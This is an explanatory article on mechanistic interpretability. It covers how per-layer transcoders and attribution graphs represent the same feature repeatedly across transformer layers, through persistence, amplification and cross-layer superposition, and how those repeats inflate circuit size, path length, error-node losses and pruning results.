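# Repeated features across layers and the size of circuits in deep transformers

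## What are per-layer features, and how are circuits built from them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, based on their internal values as well as their behaviour. Most of the work concerns transformers, the networks behind language models such as Claude and ChatGPT. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. Since about 2023, researchers have described a layer's activity in terms of *features*, learned units that ideally are active only when one recognisable concept or function is present. They then draw a *circuit*, a graph of which features affect which others on the way to an output. Each layer usually gets its own set of features, so the same concept often appears as a separate feature in successive layers, and the circuit fills with near-copies. Merging the copies makes a circuit easier to read, but it can also remove steps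 that the model actually takes.

### Inside a layer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) called its embedding. From there on, every token position has one running vector, the *residual stream*. A layer contains two blocks, and each block takes the current residual stream as input and adds its output back to it. The attention block moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer $l$ as two additions, which in slightly simplified notation are

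$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)}), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}).$$

Since blocks only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus all block outputs so far. Layer 3's output is still in the sum at layer 20, unless a block in between has cancelled it. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

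The MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons less suitable as the units of a circuit.

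The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features stored in one number, where one feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. If both are rarely active, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with several meanings can arise even where there are enough neurons for every feature.

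### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To pull the overlapping features apart, researchers train a second, wider network on the activations of the first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes the activation vector $h$ from one place in one layer and computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to $h$. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises

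$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The number of active features would be the more natural thing to penalise, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere and so gives training nothing to follow. Researchers do report that number afterwards: *L0* is the average number of features active per token. The whole collection of features is a *dictionary*, and it is large. According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, $z$ often has 32 times as many entries as $h$, or more. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly.

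A *transcoder* uses the same two equations with a different target. It takes the input $x$ of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so the first term of the loss becomes $\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|_2^2$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the prediction. A *per-layer transcoder* (PLT) does this for one layer. The new target does not seem to make the features harder to understand. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of the small model Pythia-410M, without knowing each feature's source. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, though the sample is too small to show more than rough parity.

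For tracing circuits, however, the two differ a great deal. Put one SAE before an MLP block and another after it, and ask how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second. The answer runs through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so any measured effect holds only for the input on which someone measured it. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that turns out to activate some later feature on one prompt. The measurement leaves open whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether Polish surnames have this effect on other prompts. A transcoder stands in for the whole MLP block, so the only nonlinearity left is the feature's own ReLU. Between the output of one transcoder feature and the input of a later one at the same token there is only addition along the residual stream. The direct contribution of the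 earlier feature to the later one is then

$$\underbrace{a_s}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(d_s \cdot e_t)}_{\text{fixed after training}}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the encoder vector of the target.

### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this idea into a procedure that explains one output on one prompt by building an *attribution graph*. The graph's nodes are the features active at each token position, the token embeddings, the output logits and some error terms. Its edges are the direct linear effects of nodes on one another. The team mostly used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each write to several layers, but the same steps work with per-layer transcoders. The first release of the open-source library for drawing these graphs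 used them, according to a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

Researchers first replace every MLP block with its transcoder. Two nonlinear operations still lie between features, the attention pattern and normalisation. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position takes from each earlier position. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before a block by a factor that depends on the stream itself. Researchers record the attention weights and the rescaling factors during an ordinary run of the model on the prompt, then hold them constant.

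Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information attention carried but not why attention went where it did. For example, when a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", the graph that Ameisen and colleagues obtained traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". This is true but not very informative, because the graph omits how the model found that token, which was by attending to what had followed "Aunt" before. Freezing the normalisation factor raises a related difficulty. Barez and colleagues warn that if an experimenter changes a feature enough to alter the scaling factor, the frozen factor no longer matches what the original model would do.

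Transcoders also make errors, which would compound from layer to layer. So for each prompt, the researchers take the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and token position, and add it back as a constant. Each difference is an *error node*, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. With these nodes, the rewritten model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are the right ones. For one obfuscated request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph did not show the source of the model's refusal.

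After these steps, the map from one feature to another is a sum of fixed linear maps. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$. The *virtual weight* $w_{s\to t}$ is the total effect of one unit of the source on the target's input, summed over every linear route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For per-layer features at the same token, with no route through attention, the virtual weight is the dot product above times the frozen scaling factor.

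On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey and colleagues found that Google's small model Gemma-2-2B activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream has three dimensions and the scaling factor is 1. The "Texas" feature has decoder vector (0.6, −0.2, 1.0), and the "say Austin" feature has encoder vector (0.5, 1.0, 0.4). The virtual weight is 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5. If "Texas" has activation 4, the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If the only other input is −0.5 from an error node and the bias is zero, the total input to "say Austin" is 1.5. The ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the feature's activation is also 1.5. If "Texas" had activation 1 on another prompt, the edge weight would fall to 0.5, but the virtual weight would stay the same.

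In practice, the software runs one backward pass through the frozen model for each target node, which gives the weights of all its incoming edges at once. Even so, with around a hundred active features per token, a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Each node belongs to one token position, so the number of nodes grows with the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) aims to avoid this growth by averaging over whole turns of a conversation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

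### Influence, path length and the two scores

Deciding which nodes to keep takes a measure of importance that covers indirect effects too. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the incoming edges of each node so that they sum to 1. The resulting matrix $A$ has a row for each target and a column for each source. Its square $A^2$ holds the strengths of all two-step paths, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges, $A^3$ holds those of three-step paths, and so on. The *influence matrix* adds them up:

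$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The sum has finitely many nonzero terms because edges only run forward through the network, so no path can loop. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the row of $B$ for the logit, or a probability-weighted average of its entries in the logit rows if the graph has several logits.

We can extend the Austin example to a complete graph. The edges into "say Austin" have weights of 2.0 and −0.5. Dividing their absolute values by the total gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so a node that suppresses another still counts as influential. Suppose "Texas" gets all its input from the embedding of "Dallas", and the "Austin" logit gets half its input from "say Austin" and half directly from "Texas".

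| Node | Shares of its input | Influence on the "Austin" logit |
|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" feature | 0.8 from "Texas", 0.2 from error node | 0.5 |
| "Texas" feature | 1.0 from "Dallas" embedding | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 |
| "Dallas" embedding | none | 0.9 |
| Error node | none | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

*Average path length* is the mean number of steps from the embeddings to the logits, weighting each path by its strength. Here one path has two steps and strength 0.5, and the other has three steps and strength 0.4, so the average is (2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4) / 0.9, or about 2.4. Shorter paths leave fewer links for a person to interpret.

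Two more numbers measure how much of the graph the features explain. The *replacement score* is the fraction of influence on the output that starts from token embeddings rather than error nodes. In the example, it is 0.9. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, taken over nodes with inputs and with more weight on more influential nodes. The logit has weight 1, so the example scores (1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 2.4, or about 0.96. Completeness gives partial credit to nodes that take some of their input from error nodes, while the replacement score drops much more over long chains of such nodes. If each of five successive nodes takes a tenth of its input from an error node, completeness stays at 0.9 but the replacement score falls to 0.9⁵, about 0.59.

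*Pruning* makes the graph small enough to read. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total, then does much the same for edges with a cut-off of about 98%. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand. Node counts typically fall about tenfold and edge counts about 500-fold. For one acronym prompt, the default node threshold of 0.8 left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, with pruned nodes counted as errors. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the real model. Pruning works best alongside sparse training. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the L0 in training should be about five to ten times the number of features per token wanted in the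 final graph.

### One dictionary for each layer

Training does not connect the dictionaries of different layers. The loss of a layer-12 transcoder depends only on the input and output of the layer-12 MLP. If layer 4 has written "Texas" into the residual stream, the information is still there at layers 5, 6 and 12. Wherever an MLP responds to it, that layer's transcoder lowers its loss by learning a "Texas" feature, even if layer 4's transcoder already has one. The new feature gets its own index, encoder and decoder vectors, and node in the graph, and nothing in the training marks it as a copy. Ameisen and colleagues report that per-layer transcoders do have features in many layers that perform the same function, and that all of them appear in the attribution graph.

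## Why does the same feature appear in layer after layer?

A feature can repeat across layers in five ways. The model may write a concept once and leave it in the residual stream. Later layers may strengthen it, rewrite it along a new direction, or derive it again from other inputs. Several layers may also build it together, each supplying a part. If the concept is Texas, someone reading the passages that activate the features would label them all "Texas" in all five cases, so the label doesn't show whether a later feature is left over from an earlier layer or newly computed.

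### Passive persistence

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest case, in which the model computes a feature that then stays in the residual stream for many layers. Suppose layer 4 writes a "Texas" vector of length 4, in a direction that nothing else uses, and no later block changes it. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 12 has to reconstruct the whole stream, including this vector. Without a "Texas" feature, its squared error rises by 4² = 16 whenever the concept is present. Unless the sparsity penalty is very high, the SAE will learn the feature, and so will SAEs trained after layers 5 to 11, for the same reason.

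There is good evidence that much of the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compares the stream at adjacent layers over 10 million tokens and finds that the vectors are more similar in larger models. Meaning seems to carry over too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs features from adjacent layers and compares their automatically written explanations. Pairs with very similar directions had a mean explanation similarity of 0.682, compared with 0.157 for weakly matched pairs. Most of the close pairs were features for a single token, such as the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". We would expect this if features persist, because a token's embedding is in the stream from the start and no layer has to compute it.

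The number of features that persist depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) matches features in successive layers if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95. By that standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, found evidence for nearly the opposite view, that late layers add few new features. They studied Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. For each active feature in the residual stream, they found the closest decoder vector in each of three other SAEs, trained on the previous layer's stream, the MLP output and the attention output. Then they checked which of the three matches were active at the same time. If only the match in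 the previous layer's stream was active, the feature had probably carried over from that layer. After layer 18, this group grew, while the group whose only active match was in the MLP output shrank.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.95 requires almost identical activations, and two SAEs trained separately may divide a concept differently. Lindsey and colleagues mention this randomness as a practical obstacle to matching SAE features after training. The strict count therefore probably understates how often features persist across layers. Laptev and colleagues' method can overstate it, because a closest match always exists, however poor.

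### What a repeat in a transcoder records

None of this applies directly to transcoders, because the layer-12 MLP's output does not include the "Texas" vector already in the residual stream. If the MLP adds nothing in response to "Texas", a "Texas" feature can only make the transcoder's prediction worse. Repeated features in residual-stream SAEs can therefore be pure copying, but in transcoders they appear only where an MLP writes something again, so they reflect some computation by that MLP.

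Repeated features may not have the same effect in each layer, though. Two "Texas" features in layers 5 and 12 may respond to the same text while one adds more "Texas" to the stream and the other adds "southern state" or suppresses "Oklahoma". Only the first is strictly a copy, and telling them apart requires looking at the decoder vectors. Information can also be repeated without a repeated MLP feature. An attention block can bring "Texas" in again from another token position, which shows up in the next residual-stream SAE but not as an MLP feature in the graph.

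How closely individual transcoder features follow the MLP is also in some doubt. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features nearly duplicate single MLP neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In late layers of the Gemma models, these "neuron features" account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size. They tend to reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start, and they match the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input.

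The other features vary more between training runs and do not match the Jacobian. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, almost no activations come from neuron features. A repeat in those layers is still evidence that the MLP wrote something in response to the concept. But another training run might have divided the same output among different features, so the exact number of repeats there is less reliable than the evidence that the MLP was active.

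A layer's write can also be real but have little effect. Most current transformers are *pre-norm*, meaning each block normalises its input but adds its output to the residual stream without rescaling it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the same update can substantially rotate a short residual vector but barely affect a long one. The transcoder learns to predict the update in both cases.

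### Growth of the residual stream and amplification

The length of the stream, or its *norm*, also gives an MLP a reason to write "Texas" again when the concept is already there. Because of the normalisation, a block's response depends on the size of the "Texas" vector relative to the whole. And the whole grows. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the norm grows exponentially with depth in many models, including the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and their own 18-layer research model. If it grows by a fraction $g$ per layer, a vector that one layer writes and no other layer refreshes keeps only

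$$(1+g)^{-n}$$

of its relative size after $n$ layers.

| Growth per layer | Relative size after 10 layers | After 20 layers | After 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 61% | 38% | 14% |
| 10% | 39% | 15% | 2% |

Suppose a feature needs an input above 1.0 to fire, and "Texas" gives it 2.0. If the residual stream grows 5% per layer, a feature with the same encoder vector and threshold 20 layers later would get only 0.75 and would not fire. To keep the input at 2.0, later layers have to lengthen the "Texas" vector at the same rate as the stream grows. A vector that started at length 10 must reach about 26.5, so the later layers together add about 16.5, more than the layer that first computed it.

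This is *amplification*, and Ameisen and colleagues found a clear case in their 18-layer model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a length-7 path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

It is less certain why the stream grows. Ameisen and colleagues relay a conjecture that growth makes room for new information. To delete an old vector, a layer would have to write its exact negative, which is difficult because the layer receives only the normalised stream and cannot directly measure the vector's true length. It is easier to write new information at a larger size, which makes the old information small by comparison. *LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes instead that the growth marks depth, so that a network can represent how far along the stack a layer is. Which explanation is right matters little for repeated features, because a vector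 of fixed length shrinks relative to the stream in either case.

The rate of growth matters. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which shrinks an unrefreshed vector to about a fifth of its original relative size. *LayerRoPE* reports that the norm in transformers often grows by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. Even a hundredfold increase over 48 layers would average about 10% per layer.

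But averages can hide differences between layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the first and last layers change the norm a lot and the middle layers very little. In a model like that, a "Texas" vector written at layer 10 would be nearly as easy to read at layer 20 as at layer 10, so dilution would explain few of the repeats in between.

Simple accumulation doesn't produce exponential growth either. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that each add an independent random vector of length 1. After $L$ layers the expected squared length of the sum is $L$, so the norm is about $\sqrt{L}$. From layer 20 to layer 40 the norm would grow by only 41%, and a vector written before layer 20 would keep 71% of its size relative to the sum. To overwrite the stream, however, a layer has to write a vector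 about as long as the stream itself. If successive layers scale up their outputs in this way, the growth compounds. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that growth in pre-norm transformers trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is at most exponential, though it may be far slower in a given model.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether layers strengthen features already in the residual stream. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems and computed the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. A positive value suggests that the layer is strengthening existing features, a negative value that it is erasing them, and a value near zero that it is writing something new. The values were briefly positive near the start, then negative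 for most of the first half of the network. Around the middle, they switched sharply to positive as the layers began to strengthen existing features.

This fits amplification in the second half, but is in some tension with the idea that models avoid explicit deletion. The later layers' outputs were also small relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. The measure is crude, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. It gives one number for a whole layer, which may be strengthening "Texas" while erasing something else, and overlap between features makes the sign harder to interpret.

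### Features that several layers build, move or derive again

In *cross-layer superposition*, several layers read "Dallas" and each write part of "Texas", whereas in amplification a later layer reads "Texas" and writes more of it. Lindsey and colleagues explain that two successive layers are almost parallel branches because both add to the same stream, although the first can also influence the second. If computing a feature takes one step and the model has more layers than it needs, it can split that step between the two, as though they were one wide layer. Per-layer transcoders then learn a "Texas" feature in each layer. Unlike the Copenhagen features, neither has to activate the other.

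Some of Csordás and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. When they skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the later layers' outputs changed little, yet the skipped layers were about as important to the final prediction as earlier ones, so layers in the second half seem to work largely independently of one another. The team also trained linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one, and found that layers at the same relative depth corresponded best. The deeper model therefore appears to spread similar computations over more layers. Neither experiment examined individual features, though, and layers can work independently on entirely different things. There is also little theory on how much a model could gain by sharing features in this way. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on the number of features a network can hold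 when the features extend over several layers.

An MLP can also read a concept along one direction and write it along another. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of this with a crosscoder, a dictionary that has one set of feature activations but separate decoder vectors for each place it covers. They trained it on the stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For features with a substantial presence in both, the two directions were on average positively correlated, but only weakly and with a lot of variation. The team suggests that MLPs relay many features without any nonlinear change, "but along a different axis".

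Relaying makes a feature drift even if its old direction remains in the stream. Say the stream holds 4 units of "Texas" in one direction, and an MLP adds 3 units at right angles to it. Both parts appear whenever the concept does, so the next SAE can represent "Texas" with their sum, which has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8 with the original direction. If a later MLP adds 3 more units at right angles to both, the similarity falls to about 0.69. A search for features with matching directions might then treat the first and last versions as unrelated, even though no layer has removed anything.

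Finally, a later layer may compute the same concept from different inputs. Layer 4 might derive "Texas" from "Dallas". Attention might then bring in information about Houston from an earlier sentence, and layer 9 might derive "Texas" from that. The two features would look alike, but deleting one would remove a separate line of evidence from the circuit.

A repeated feature can have several of these causes at once. In the Copenhagen graph, the early Copenhagen features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. A late Copenhagen feature in that chain is therefore partly an amplified copy of the earlier ones and partly inferred from "Denmark".

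### How features change across an 18-layer model

In preliminary work, Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model. Each feature has a decoder vector at every layer. The vector's length shows how strong the feature is at that layer, and its direction shows which direction in the residual stream represents the feature.

In a random sample of 50 features, most were strongest at one layer and weaker in the layers before and after it. The change was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many features kept substantial strength through most or all of the model. Before training, the team had rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer would contribute about equally, which means a feature's strength is measured relative to the size of the stream. Some of the fading after the peak could therefore be dilution, in which the stream grows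 but later layers add nothing to the feature's vector. Dilution can't explain a gradual rise before the peak, because a vector written by only one layer would be strongest at that layer.

The directions drifted as well. In a sample of 36 features, most directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still changed substantially, even between layers where the feature remained strong. In a stream with 2,304 dimensions, like that of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a feature's direction can change a lot and still be far more stable than chance. One feature kept a fairly steady direction for as long as it was strong, while another lasted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues took the drift as a sign that residual connections do not simply pass these features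 along unchanged.

Lindsey and colleagues left open whether the layers were building features together. Cross-layer superposition would make a feature form gradually, but a feature could also arise entirely in one layer and be amplified in the next. Suppose "Texas" has strength 2 after layer 4 and strength 4 after layer 5. Both layers may have read "Dallas" and contributed 2 units each, or layer 5 may have read layer 4's "Texas" and doubled it. The crosscoder would learn the same decoder vectors in both cases, because it records how strong a feature is at each layer but not what each layer read to produce it. They wrote that researchers would ideally use circuit analysis to find that out.

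## How much do repeated features enlarge a circuit?

If each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that lasts for five layers takes up five nodes. In their crosscoder note, Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a small hypothetical circuit, in which 13 nodes describe a computation that needs only three.

### Counting nodes and edges

In the example, features 1 and 2 are already in the residual stream at layer L and stay there through layer L+4. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, perhaps with an "and", to form feature 3, which then also lasts through layer L+4. SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer would find these nodes and edges:

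| Feature | Layers where present | Nodes | Edges from its own earlier copy | Edges from other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L to L+4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | L to L+4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | L+2 to L+4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 13 | 10 | 4 |

Ten of the 14 edges represent only persistence, meaning that a feature is present in one layer because it was present in the layer before. The other four represent computation, since two MLPs each read features 1 and 2. With one node per feature, two edges would be enough, one from each of these features to feature 3.

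In general, $F$ features that each last $D$ layers produce $FD$ nodes and $F(D-1)$ persistence edges. Representing each feature once would take only $F$ nodes and no persistence edges. Twenty features lasting ten layers each would therefore take 200 nodes and 180 persistence edges instead of 20 nodes. If some features last longer than others, the number of nodes is multiplied by the average lifespan, which in the earlier example is 13/3, or about 4.3 layers. The number of computation edges depends on how many layers compute each feature. If $s$ layers each compute a feature from the same $m$ inputs, it gets $sm$ computation edges instead of $m$.

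This example uses residual-stream SAEs, but most attribution graphs use transcoders. A transcoder graph of the same circuit would be much smaller, because transcoders only have features where an MLP writes something. Suppose one earlier MLP writes feature 1, another writes feature 2, and no later layer amplifies them. Features 1 and 2 then have one node each, and feature 3 has two, one for each MLP that helps to build it. The graph has four nodes, so merging the repeats would remove only one.

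Transcoder graphs become large when later MLPs keep writing the same concept to the residual stream. The edges can multiply faster than the nodes, since every later layer can directly read what an earlier feature wrote. Seven copies in consecutive layers could have six edges if each copy connects only to the next, or 21 if every pair is connected. If two concepts each have seven copies in the same seven layers, and each concept also feeds the other, their 14 nodes could have 84 edges.

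### The Copenhagen graph

Something similar happens on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which "Denmark" correctly completes. Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph for their 18-layer model twice, once with per-layer transcoders and once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each dictionary had 10 million features in total.

The per-layer graph contains the path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Layer 0 has no MLP, so 17 layers can have transcoder features, and the path runs through about two fifths of them. In the cross-layer graph, all of these features collapse into features at layer 1, the first layer with an MLP. This is possible because a cross-layer feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. When layer 8 adds more "Copenhagen" to the stream, the layer-1 feature can account for the addition without a separate Copenhagen feature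 at layer 8.

The Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, which adds more nodes to the per-layer graph. An attribution graph can't contain loops, so it has to show Copenhagen in one layer, Denmark in a later layer, Copenhagen again in a layer after that, and so on, with new nodes for every round. The cross-layer graph leaves out the whole exchange, which makes it easier to read but may hide steps that the model takes.

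Ameisen and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate amplification, and they don't report how often chains of this length occur. Seven copies is therefore an example of how bad the repetition can get, and we can't assume it is typical.

### What the path lengths measure

Long chains also make it slower to trace an effect to its origin. Suppose a feature in layer 10 responds to a concept that the model first computed in layer 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that with per-layer SAEs, attribution has to pass through a chain of copies in the layers between. If the layer-1 feature writes directly to layer 10, attribution can "hop back" to layer 1 in one step.

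Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 3.7 for per-layer transcoders and 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder, a reduction of 38%. Each figure is an average over the paths in one graph, and both graphs are of the same prompt, a capital-city analogy that is almost certainly the Copenhagen prompt. The team also compared unpruned graphs on 260 short passages of ordinary text. Cross-layer graphs had shorter paths there too, but the team reports this as curves of how much influence travels along paths of each length and gives no overall average. The finding that paths get shorter is therefore fairly well supported, but the size of the reduction comes from one example.

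Average path length is also a poor guide to the number of repeated nodes. It weights each path by its strength, and there are usually shortcuts around the copies. Suppose there are seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The first gets all its input from the "Copenhagen" token. Each later one gets half its input from the copy before it and half directly from the token, and the output logit gets all its input from the seventh. If $T_k$ is the average number of steps from the token to copy $k$, then

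$$T_1 = 1, \qquad T_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}T_{k-1},$$

which gives $T_7 \approx 2.0$. One more step leads to the logit, so the average path length is about 3. Merging the seven copies into one would bring it down to 2. The graph would have a seventh as many Copenhagen nodes, but its average path would be only a third shorter. A fall from 3.7 to 2.3 could therefore go with a much larger fall in the number of nodes.

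### Broken chains and lost influence

A longer chain is also more likely to break. If one of the seven Copenhagen features is missing from its layer's dictionary, the information about Copenhagen that the layer writes ends up in its error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the chain can't be traced back past that point. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking". If each dictionary had a 95% chance of containing its Copenhagen feature, independently of the others, all seven would be present only about 70% of the time.

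Amplifying features may be especially likely to go missing, because each one can be small. In the earlier example of a residual stream growing by 5% per layer, a vector of length 10 had to reach 26.5 over 20 layers. Each layer's share of that growth is only between 0.5 and 1.3. Now take the simplest training loss, squared error plus $\lambda$ times the activation, and a feature whose decoder vector has length 1. If the MLP writes a vector of length $w$ in the decoder's direction and the feature has activation $z$, the loss is

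$$(w-z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

This is lowest at $z = w - \lambda/2$, or at $z = 0$ if $w$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 3$, the cut-off is 1.5. The original write, of length 10, is worth representing with a feature. Each of the 20 amplifying writes is too small, even though together they add 16.5, so all the amplification would end up in error nodes. The value of $\lambda$ here is invented, and other sparsity penalties have other cut-offs, but under all of them a small write is less worth representing than a large one.

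Features usually get part of their input from error nodes, so even in a complete chain, the share of input that can be traced back to the prompt shrinks with each hop. If 90% of the input at each hop comes from features or tokens, that share is $0.9^n$ after $n$ hops.

| Traceable input at each hop | After 2 hops | After 7 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 70% |
| 90% | 81% | 48% |
| 78% | 61% | 18% |

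The last row uses the completeness score of one per-layer graph that Ameisen and colleagues published, so 90% may be optimistic. The loss is only in how much of the signal the features explain, since the model itself still carries all of it.

These figures assume that the token's influence reaches each copy only through the copy before it, which overstates the loss if there are shortcuts. In the seven-copy example with shortcuts, suppose error nodes supply 10% of each copy's input and the rest splits evenly between the previous copy and the token. About 82% of the seventh copy's input is then traceable to the token, compared with 48% without shortcuts. The damage a chain does depends on how much of the influence passes through it, which can't be determined by counting its nodes.

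Untraceable influence is a serious problem in practice. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues from five organisations concludes that error nodes are often so common that researchers cannot trace the important circuits. Shi and colleagues also find that when feature circuits include error nodes for the residual stream, removing those nodes severely disrupts the model. Neither source distinguishes errors caused by long chains of repeated features from errors the dictionaries would make anyway.

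### What pruning does to repeats

Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, but it doesn't reliably solve the problem. It ranks nodes one at a time, so the result depends on how a concept's influence is spread across its copies.

Suppose seven layers build copies of the same concept in parallel, each with an influence of 0.05, in a graph that also has 14 unrelated nodes with an influence of 0.10 each. The total influence is 1.75, so the default threshold of 80% is 1.4. The 14 unrelated nodes add up to exactly 1.4, so pruning removes all seven copies. As a single node, the concept would have had an influence of 0.35 and ranked first.

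In an amplification chain, repeats cause the opposite error. If each copy gets its whole input from the previous one, all the copies have the same influence. Seven copies with an influence of 0.5 each contribute 3.5 to the total, and 15 other nodes with an influence of 0.1 each bring it to 5. The threshold keeps the seven copies and only five of the other nodes. If one node replaced the chain, the total would fall to 2, and the threshold would keep that node and 11 of the others. Repeating the feature therefore excludes six nodes that might have been informative.

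Pruning can also break chains. When Lindsey and colleagues compute scores for a pruned graph in the joint report, they add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token position. Removing one copy from the middle of a chain therefore has the same effect on the trace as if the dictionary had never learned that copy.

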